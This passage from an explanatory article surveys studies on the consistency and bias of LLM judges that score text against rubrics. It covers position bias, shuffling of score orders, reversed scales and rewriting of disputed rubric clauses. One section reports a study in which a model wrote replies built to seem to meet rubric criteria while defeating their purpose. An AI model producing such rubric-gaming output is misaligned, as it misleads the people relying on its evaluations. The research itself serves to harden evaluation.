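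More detailed instructions often made judges more consistent. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of conversations, the detailed instructions reduced the measure of inconsistency from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking the model to reason first reduced it to 0.01. The study recommends both, but when GPT-4o-mini had the detailed instructions, asking it to reason first made it less consistent on all five criteria.

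### Fixing the rubric instead of varying it

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system that uses one fixed wording instead of mixing several. A language model converts the rubric into a detailed checklist once, and the system reuses it unchanged for every text. For each item, the judge decides whether a quality is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text, which software checks where it can. A statistical formula then converts these decisions into a score, using 200 human-scored texts to match how people use the scale.

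On a set of American school essays, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human markers was 0.46 when it applied the rubric directly and 0.71 with RULERS, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Some of that gain comes from the 200 human scores, which the direct method did not use. With the same kind of statistical correction, the direct method reached 0.54. On summaries, RULERS had a much smaller advantage over the corrected direct method, 0.40 against 0.37.

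Fixing the checklist modestly improved agreement with people. When Hong and colleagues had the judge interpret the original rubric afresh for each text but kept the other steps, agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07 across four datasets. They also tested the system with a reworded rubric and with the criteria in reverse order. Its agreement stayed relatively stable, while that of methods that put the rubric straight into the prompt tended to shift more. The system's final correction may explain part of this stability, because it can remove a general harshness that a new wording introduces.

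A fixed checklist makes scores repeatable and easier to audit, but it does not remove W. The model writes the checklist from one interpretation of the rubric, and every text is then scored under that interpretation. Mixing wordings would average out some of the resulting error but require more calls. An evaluator could do both by generating several checklists, fixing them all and averaging their scores, though Hong and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that a checklist may preserve the faults of a vague or incomplete rubric.

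## Shuffling the order of scores and criteria

If every wording of a judge prompt lists the scores from 1 to 5, averaging over the wordings cannot remove an effect of that order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by shuffling the order. They tested six open-weight judges, two each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 families, on four datasets. MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench contain chatbot replies. The other two, HANNA (short stories) and SummEval (news summaries), also include human scores.

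### Scoring as a multiple-choice question

The prompt in this study describes each score on its own line, from "Score 1" to "Score 5", and the judge picks one, as in a multiple-choice question. LLM judges that compare two replies sometimes favour whichever comes first. A judge scoring a single text could likewise favour the first or last line in the list of scores.

If 5 is always on the bottom line and a judge often picks it, we can't tell whether the texts are good or the judge favours the bottom line. Xu and colleagues therefore put every score in every position equally often, a method they call balanced permutation. On a three-level scale, moving the first number of 123 to the end gives 231, and repeating the step gives 312. Doing the same with 321 gives 213 and 132. The last two columns of the table show an invented judge that, when a text falls between 2 and 3, picks whichever score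 comes later in the list.

| Order | First line | Second line | Third line | Score chosen | Line chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Third |
| 231 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Second |
| 312 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Third |
| 321 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Second |
| 213 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Third |
| 132 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Third |

Each score appears twice on each line, so a judge that always gave this text a 2 would choose every line twice. The invented judge chooses the third line four times and the first line never, which shows its position bias. Its scores average 2.5, a fair summary of its uncertainty. With the usual order alone, it would have given a 3 on every repeated call.

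With three levels, this procedure produces all six possible orders. With five levels, it needs only ten of the 120. In both cases, each score appears twice on each line.

### A bias that differs between judges

A judge with no position bias would choose each of five lines 20% of the time. The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last lines, and the gain in its correlation with human scores from using ten balanced orders instead of ten calls with the usual order. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

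| Judge | HANNA: first / last line | HANNA: gain | SummEval: first / last line | SummEval: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% / 18.9% | +0.075* | 27.8% / 16.8% | +0.083* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% / 20.6% | +0.021 | 20.3% / 21.1% | +0.018* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% / 21.2% | −0.009 | 20.9% / 23.7% | +0.050* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% / 24.3% | +0.076* | 18.4% / 22.9% | +0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% / 24.9% | −0.004 | 21.6% / 24.3% | +0.035* |
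| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% / 29.3% | +0.070* | 11.5% / 31.4% | +0.027* |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first line and Gemma-3-27B the last, while GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias. All the judges had the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the model, and no single order will suit every judge.

Xu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates a judge's preference for a position from its preference for a score. Each option has an appeal:

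appeal = fit to the text + preference for the score + preference for the position

The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its appeal. The standard deviation of the position term was 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B. Moving an option to a position that raises its appeal by 0.72 roughly doubles its odds against any other option (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05).

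Changing the instructions removed only part of this term. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced it by 1% on average, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%. Describing the levels in prose instead of a list increased it by 21%. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it most, by 34%. Raising the temperature had no effect, and more reasoning effort did not reliably help.

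Changing the number of levels did not eliminate the bias either. For five of the six judges, it was smallest with three or five levels and larger with two or nine. However, the nine-level test covered only HANNA and SummEval, where the bias tended to be strongest anyway.

### Three ways to spend ten calls

To find out whether shuffling improves scores, Xu and colleagues made ten calls per text under each of three conditions: ten balanced orders, ten random orders, and the usual order every time. Balanced and random orders did about equally well. Their correlations with human scores differed by at most 0.015, and significantly in only 2 of 12 comparisons. An evaluator can therefore shuffle at random without working out a balanced set.

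Balanced orders did significantly better than the repeated usual order in 8 of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. The researchers conclude that shuffling improves agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges, but a test for position bias is only a rough guide to whether shuffling will help. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B fit the conclusion and gained on both datasets. Gemma-3-12B was the second most biased judge on HANNA, mostly because it chose unevenly among the middle lines, yet it gained nothing there. Qwen3.5-27B was less biased and had one of the largest gains.

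Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%. The error model predicts similar figures. If order errors are independent, three orders should remove 74% as much variance as ten, and five should remove 89%.

Repeating the usual order ten times produced only 8% of the gain, because at a temperature of zero nearly every repeat returned the same score. Averaging across different orders also produces finer scores. A text that receives seven 4s and three 3s averages 3.7, which separates it from one that receives ten 4s. Raising the temperature for Qwen3.5-9B increased its correlation with HANNA's human scores from 0.22 to 0.31 but did not reduce position bias. The researchers attribute the increase to these finer averages. Some of the gain from shuffling may have the same cause, so an evaluator should also compare shuffling with repeated calls at a higher temperature.

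### How often the best answer changes

Each prompt in MT-Bench, Vicuna-Bench and SummEval has four competing answers. Xu and colleagues ranked these answers twice, once using scores from balanced orders and once using scores from the usual order. The top answer differed for 27% of prompts on average, with a range of 15% to 41% depending on the judge and dataset. Developers who use a judge to choose the best of several answers, or to reward a model during training, would therefore favour a different answer for about a quarter of prompts.

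Two unrelated rankings of four answers would have different top answers 75% of the time, so the rankings clearly have much in common. But ties could explain many of the changes. Suppose that on half the prompts, the usual order gives two answers the same top score and the software picks one of them arbitrarily. Averages over ten orders rarely tie, so they would put one of the two ahead, and half the time it would not be the one the software picked. The top answer would then change on 25% of prompts, even if the two sets of scores never ranked any two answers in opposite orders.

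The paper does not report how often answers tied or how it broke ties. GPT-OSS-120B changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts despite having almost no position bias, which suggests that much of the effect has another source. Xu and colleagues attribute the changes to variation in the scores of individual texts. Comparing rankings from two separate sets of random orders would show how often the top answer changes when both rankings use fine-grained averages. If it still changes often, the answers are probably too close for the judge to separate.

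### Letters, Roman numerals and reference answers

Other details of a rubric's presentation can also affect scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the order or labels of the scores for five judges on four datasets. The table covers the largest and smallest differences in robustness that they highlight, using results from BiGGen Bench, a set of chatbot replies with human scores. For each judge, it shows the share of scores that changed and the Spearman correlation with the human scores.

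| Presentation of the scores | GPT-4o: changed | GPT-4o: correlation | Qwen3-8B: changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (usual) | | 0.567 | | 0.509 |
| 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters, E to A | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals, i to v | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

Listing the scores from 5 down to 1 changed almost half of Qwen3-8B's scores, but their correlation with human scores rose slightly, so the changes did not necessarily make the scores worse. Some scores would also have changed even with the same prompt, because a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output. The study did not repeat the unchanged prompt for comparison.

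Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as descending order or letter grades, but warn against a fully random order because it tends to reduce accuracy. This does not necessarily contradict the advice to shuffle, because they tested random order with a single call per text, while Xu and colleagues averaged ten. A shuffled list can make any one score less accurate, especially from a small judge, but the average over several lists can still be better. The recommendation of unconventional formats is weaker because the improvements are small and vary by judge, so an evaluator would need human scores to find out which format suits a particular model.

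Adding a reference answer had a larger effect. When the prompt included an example answer worth 5, 35% to 49% of scores changed, depending on the judge and dataset. Unlike a new label, an example shows the judge what a good answer contains, and agreement with human scores generally improved. Examples worth 1 to 4 were riskier because DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give other answers scores close to the example's. The examples worth 5 came with the datasets, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 generated the others, so the comparison may partly reflect where the examples came from.

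### Reversing the meaning of the numbers

Shuffling keeps each number with its description, so it cannot correct a preference for the number itself. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found such preferences when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored summaries from 1 to 100. The models often gave 90 or 95 and almost never scored below 60. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) proposes asking a model for random numbers to find out which it favours, then correcting its scores accordingly.

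In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the link between number and meaning by reversing the scale, so that 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent". They subtracted each reversed score from 6 to restore the usual scale, so a judge that followed the descriptions would give the same result with either scale. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks at a temperature of zero. Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, they repeated the unchanged prompt to allow for noise.

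On SummEval, reversing the scale affected Gemma-4-31B much more than GPT-5.4. Gemma gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the normal scale was repeated but 80.8% of the time when it was reversed, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4's agreement fell by only 4.2 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Without the repeat, the two judges would have looked equally robust. Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

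The loss was usually smallest for criteria that a judge could check against a source, such as whether a summary's claims match the article. It tended to be larger for coherence and relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that a judge relies more on the numbers when it has to work out its own standard.

If the prompt still runs from 1 to 5, reversing the scale also moves the description of an excellent answer from the end of the list to the beginning, so the results may include some position bias. For the four open-weight judges, the reversed scores were about as accurate as the normal ones. Average correlations with human ratings differed by less than 0.01, and accuracy on paired answers differed by less than a percentage point in 10 of 12 comparisons. This makes it less likely that the results come from judges making mistakes on an unfamiliar scale, which should have made the reversed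 scores less accurate.

Reversing the score scale is better supported as a test of a judge than as a way to improve its scores. Averaging one normal and one reversed score gave higher accuracy than a single normal score in 17 of 21 tests on paired answers, but the advantage mostly disappeared when both methods used two calls. In 20 such comparisons, mixing directions never clearly beat both two normal calls and two reversed calls. On RewardBench, for example, mixing raised Gemma-4-31B's accuracy by 2.8 points over two normal calls but by only 0.2 over two reversed ones, so most of the benefit in that case seems to come from using the reversed scale.

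### Scoring criteria together or separately

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the order of criteria in a prompt affects the scores. They rotated HANNA's six criteria and SummEval's four in the same balanced way, asking for a score from 1 to 5 on each. They ran a separate test for each judge and criterion, and in 58 of 60 tests the score depended on the criterion's position in the list.

The average gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points across judges and datasets. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. The same judge's engagement scores for the stories were 0.52 points above their average when engagement was the first criterion and 0.25 points below when it was the fourth. Shuffling the criteria significantly improved agreement with people in 6 of 12 comparisons, and random orders again did about as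 well as balanced ones.

These effects may not come from position alone. An LLM produces its scores one after another, and each score becomes part of the input for the next. In a balanced rotation, the fourth criterion follows one of only two sequences of three others, so the judge could be reacting to those particular criteria.

Stureborg and colleagues found signs of this when GPT-4 scored summaries on four criteria in one response. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. A summary can be fluent and well organised but wrong, so the two scores should not match this closely. In a separate test, GPT-3.5's agreement with experts on coherence fell only modestly, from 0.400 when it scored coherence first to 0.368 when it scored coherence last. The high correlation could also come from GPT-4 making one overall judgement of each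 summary before giving any score.

People show a similar halo effect, in which a general impression, or a judgement of one quality, influences the marks for others. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found that crowdworkers' ratings varied less when they rated several criteria together, probably because of a halo effect. Sunkavalli found that, on two sets of American school essays, no LLM judge had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human markers. However, the measured size of the effect depended heavily on how the analysis was set up. For the same human markers, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

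Scoring each criterion in its own call removes the order of the criteria and stops one score from influencing the next. Evidence that this improves accuracy is mixed, as Huynh and colleagues' results for GPT-4o showed. *Multi-Crit* (2025) compared separate scoring with joint scoring, where one call covers all the criteria, for four leading models that judge images and text. Joint scoring consistently reduced the accuracy of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on reasoning tasks but had mixed effects on open-ended ones. It also generally made models worse at detecting when one answer was better on one criterion and worse on another, even though the prompt included an instruction to judge each criterion independently.

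The choice may matter less for some newer judges. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on 5,003 combinations of text and criterion. Both methods gave the same answer to their main question, which was whether cheaper classifiers could replace LLM judges. They also note that with separate calls, the cost rises much less than the number of calls. Separate calls are a sensible default for evaluators who can afford them, especially when the criteria are likely to conflict.

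### Seeded shuffling in Autorubric

The software framework *Autorubric* scores each criterion in a separate call and shuffles the options by default. The evaluator gives each option a fixed value, such as 0 for "unclear", 0.5 for "somewhat clear" and 1 for "very clear". The judge returns the number of its chosen option in the shuffled list, and the software looks up that option's value, so an option's position doesn't affect how many points it is worth.

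Random shuffling would normally make an evaluation hard to reproduce. *Autorubric* solves this by deriving each text's seed, the number that determines a random-number generator's output, from a single master seed. The order differs between texts, but anyone who uses the same master seed gets the same orders.

With one call per criterion, each score still comes from only one order. As in Pew's surveys, shuffling keeps one order from influencing every score in the same way. This helps with averages over many texts, but each individual score is still fully affected by its own order. An evaluator who needs reliable individual scores should average several orders for each text. When comparing rival answers to one question, it also makes sense to use the same set of orders for all of them.

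The framework's own test provides little evidence about whether shuffling affects accuracy. The researchers turned shuffling off for three judges scoring 80 chatbot conversations on six criteria, and ran each version only once. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's gain is probably variation between runs, because the entire net gain came from the one yes/no criterion and the documented settings apply shuffling only to criteria with a list of options.

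### Errors that every order shares

Shuffling leaves the content of the rubric unchanged, so it cannot add a missing criterion or correct a standard that is too strict. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled the options for three LLM judges scoring ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, but the judges matched the human label only 14% to 30% of the time. A human rater matched the other raters 51% of the time. Some of this gap arises because nearly half of the raters' averages fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

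On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, all three LLM judges also scored lower on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest the raters may have followed conventions the rubric did not state. The judges read the researchers' own version of each rubric, while the raters used the original instructions. Averaging over more orderings of the scores and criteria would not close that gap.

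On ELLIPSE, the three LLM judges and a classifier agreed with one another at 0.38, on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more, but with the human labels at only 0.18, so checking agreement among judges would not have revealed the problem. For unclear standards, Camuffo and colleagues point to defining each level with concrete examples of behaviour, a remedy psychologists developed for human raters. For the housing charity's chatbot, that could mean replacing "sounds curt" with examples of replies that would and would not lose a point.

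## Rewriting the rubric lines on which judges disagree

When several LLM judges apply the same rubric and reach different verdicts, a line of the rubric may be ambiguous. An evaluator could find and clarify such lines without collecting new human ratings. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether clarifying them brings the judges' verdicts closer to people's or only closer to one another's.

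### Finding the disputed lines

The panel had five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure has four steps:

1. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric for each quality, such as a summary's fluency, into separate clauses.
2. The judges apply every clause to a fifth of the texts. They answer pass, fail or not applicable, and give a short reason.
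3. For each clause, the researchers calculate how often the ten possible pairs of judges differ. They select the most disputed clauses, up to five per quality and never more than half.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, using the texts that split the judges and the reasons they gave. Where possible, it adds examples that all five judges passed or failed.

The judges then score the remaining texts with the edited rubric. Human ratings play no part until the final comparison.

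Any improvement might come from editing in general, since adding examples and context also helped GPT-4o in Huynh and colleagues' essay study. Han and Kim therefore made a control version of each rubric, in which the same editor, with the same instructions, rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. Each version had 23 rewritten clauses across three datasets.

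The experiment took 129,770 judge requests, including tests of three other versions of each rubric. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses before the main scoring began. They decided to count a change in Krippendorff's alpha, their measure of agreement between judges, only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

### More consensus on one dataset of three

The datasets were SummEval's news summaries, a sample of physicians' verdicts from HealthBench, and USR's chatbot replies, which people had rated on six qualities. The table shows how rewriting the disputed clauses changed agreement, with 95% intervals in brackets.

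| Dataset | Between judges, against the original | Between judges, against the control | With people, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

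On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646 when the editor rewrote the disputed clauses, but was 0.572 when the editor rewrote the control clauses. Choosing clauses by disagreement therefore mattered. Extra examples cannot explain the difference, because the editor added them to more of the control clauses (16 of 23) than the disputed ones (12 of 23).

The USR gain was below the threshold, and the control produced most of it too. HealthBench was a weak test because the editor rewrote only 5 of its 34 criteria. Those 5 covered 15% of the cases, so alpha on those cases would have had to rise by roughly 0.33 to raise the overall alpha by 0.05. The apparent fall in agreement with physicians was not significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

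SummEval's result for human agreement rules out a large gain but not a small one. Han and Kim compared the experts' ratings with the average of the five judges, and averaging already cancels much of the difference between judges. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one judge, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average as

5 × 0.577 / (1 + 4 × 0.577) ≈ 0.87

before the rewrite, and 0.90 after it. Even if the judges' differences had been pure noise around the experts' standard, this improvement would have raised the correlation with the experts by only about 0.01. The interval easily includes that. By the same reasoning, clearer clauses could help more when an evaluator uses a single judge, but only if the editor chooses the right reading.

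On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the control clauses, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. This is weak evidence against targeting the disputed clauses, because none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero and all three would have the same sign a quarter of the time by chance. The additional examples in the control may also have raised its agreement.

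### How a clearer line can make every judge wrong

Suppose the housing charity's rubric requires "every option open to the tenant", and a reply describes the two options most likely to work. Three judges take the line to mean realistic options and give the reply a 5. The other two think it includes options that are unlikely to work and give the reply a 3. The average is 4.2, while the charity's advisers would give a 5.

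The editor knows that the judges disagree, but not what the charity meant. If it changes the line to "every realistic option", all five judges give a 5 and the error disappears. If it changes the line to "every legal option, however unlikely", all five agree on a 3, and the error grows from 0.8 points to 2. In the error model, a difference between judges has then become part of the shared error A.

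The editor in this study belongs to the same model family as three of the five judges, so it may have favoured readings those three already shared. Han and Kim also used only one editor and one round of rewriting, and a different editor might have resolved the same clauses differently. SummEval's human ratings are averages from three experts, and noise in them makes a real improvement harder to detect.

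Searching for disagreement also misses errors that the judges share. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, the judges graded a reply that did nothing but ask for such information. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the reply failed, then recorded that it met the criterion. GPT-6 Luna returned the same wrong verdict. This criterion was not among the five selected for rewriting, and the mistake would have produced no disagreement if the whole panel had made it.

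### What judges share and what people share

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured how far judges' shared standards differ from people's. Five LLM judges and three people rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
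|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

If judges and people were measuring the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a person on linguistic acceptability would be √(0.356 × 0.357) ≈ 0.36. It was 0.21, which implies a correlation of about 0.58 between the judges' shared standard and the people's. The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality, where the requirements leave less room for interpretation.

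Adding judges improved agreement with people, but only up to a point. For linguistic acceptability, one judge's scores correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores, and the average of five judges correlated at about 0.38. Mukherjee and colleagues' projection for an unlimited number of similar judges corresponds to 0.40, while a third person reached 0.43. This small gap understates the difference between judges and people because it compares a whole panel of judges with one person, and averaging several people would raise the human figure as well.

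Only one of the rubrics had checkable requirements, so the contrast with the other two may depend on that rubric. Judges agreed more with one another than with people, but the gap varied widely by language and almost vanished in Telugu.

### Surface features and missing knowledge

Judges may agree because they respond to the same easily visible features. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes an investment pitch for a Chinese company that planned to sell tutoring to schoolchildren. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10, praising its tone, format and projections. Both models missed that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

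Song and colleagues then had each judge recall relevant knowledge, list biases that might affect it, write its own rubric and score the pitch again. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, both because of the ban and inconsistent figures. Gemini still gave it 9.9. The judges agreed less because two of them had found serious faults.

This method reduced the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 on writing by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 on writing by Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues conclude that the judges had originally agreed largely because of surface features. But the judges had also stopped using a common rubric, and a judge scoring atmosphere can disagree with one scoring factual accuracy even if neither was superficial before.

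In a further experiment, the average correlation was 0.24 when each judge wrote its own rubric and 0.62 when the judges shared only five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) and still wrote their own criteria under them. The paper's claim that sharing only the rubric's structure restored 62% of total agreement is based on this increase of 0.38, which is 62% of the final correlation.

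That percentage depends on the starting point. The paper's main comparison gives 0.43 and 0.53 for judges using the same method on the same two models' writing. Starting from those figures, the share would be about 23%. The restored agreement may be real, because the judges can see from the headings which qualities to assess. But the result shows that an evaluator cannot treat agreement under a shared rubric as evidence that the judges would have chosen the same standards independently.

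Song and colleagues argue for adding domain knowledge to rubrics. Having judges recall such knowledge before scoring raised the correlation between them by 0.22 for educational writing and 0.27 for academic writing, where professionals have established standards, but lowered it by 0.06 for literature. The study had no human ratings, so it cannot show that the new scores were more accurate in general. The tutoring case is persuasive because anyone can check the ban. A rubric author who knows about the ban could state it in the rubric, so that the result would not depend on each judge recalling it.

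### Removing disputed criteria

An evaluator could also delete disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, do this without human ratings. They give each criterion a score of

(texts on which all judges agree + 1) / (all texts + 2)

and, at their strictest setting, keep those that score at least 0.80. If the judges are unanimous on 9 of 10 texts, the criterion scores 0.83 and stays. If they are unanimous on 8, it scores 0.75 and goes.

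On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, filtering raised the judges' agreement with people from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. The two figures cover different sets of criteria, so the gain is hard to compare with Han and Kim's result, though it looks far better. Removing the lines that are hard to apply will raise average agreement even if the judges get no better at applying the rest. A filtered rubric for a legal memo might keep "cites the relevant statute" and lose "the argument is persuasive", so the total would no longer measure persuasiveness. Plurality voting across wordings has a similar weakness, because it gives no score to the texts that divide the judge.

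On two groups of financial tasks, the filter discarded more than half of the criteria, keeping 286 of 624 in one and 81 of 195 in the other. On JudgmentBench, consensus on a criterion correlated only weakly (0.127) with how well it matched human judgement. The judges were also still more lenient than people, giving positive verdicts 56% to 63% of the time, against 47% for the human labels. Chen and colleagues say the method needs at least three judges to be informative.

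### Repairing a rubric with people's preferences

Human judgements can identify criteria that judges apply consistently but that do not reflect what people value. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) begins with pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. A model lists the qualities on which the replies in each pair differ, then merges the lists into a rubric of 20 criteria. Some of these, such as length, may distinguish many pairs even though the longer reply is preferred only about half the time. The repair keeps only the criteria on which the preferred reply usually scores higher.

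The repaired rubrics raised the judges' accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6% across four datasets, three judges and two prompt formats. Agreement between judges, measured with a slightly different panel, fell from an alpha of 0.531 to 0.499. Choosing rubrics by agreement alone would therefore have favoured the less accurate originals.

Accuracy improved by an average of 10.6 percentage points on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people, but by only one to two points on each of the others. Judges with no rubric did about as well as those with the repaired rubrics, averaging 68.7% compared with 68.5%. These averages leave out one combination in which DeepSeek-V3 often refused the no-rubric format. The repair seems mainly to have undone the harm caused by the first set of criteria.

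Roy and colleagues also tried making the original rubric harder to exploit. One model wrote replies that appeared to meet a criterion but violated its purpose, for example by adding citations to unsupported claims. An editor then added exceptions and clearer conditions to the criteria. The share of these attacks that earned a high score fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell by only 0.012 and accuracy at predicting preferences was essentially unchanged, at 64.9%. Another model judged which attacks had succeeded, and in a check of 42 replies, people confirmed 73% of the cases it had flagged.

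Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. The study of maths tutors' remarks supports using human judgement for the second step, since showing a model the disputed cases helped only when experts had labelled and explained them. The housing charity could ask two advisers to mark the replies on which the judges disagreed about "every option", rewrite the line to match the advisers' reasons, and test it on other replies they had already marked.
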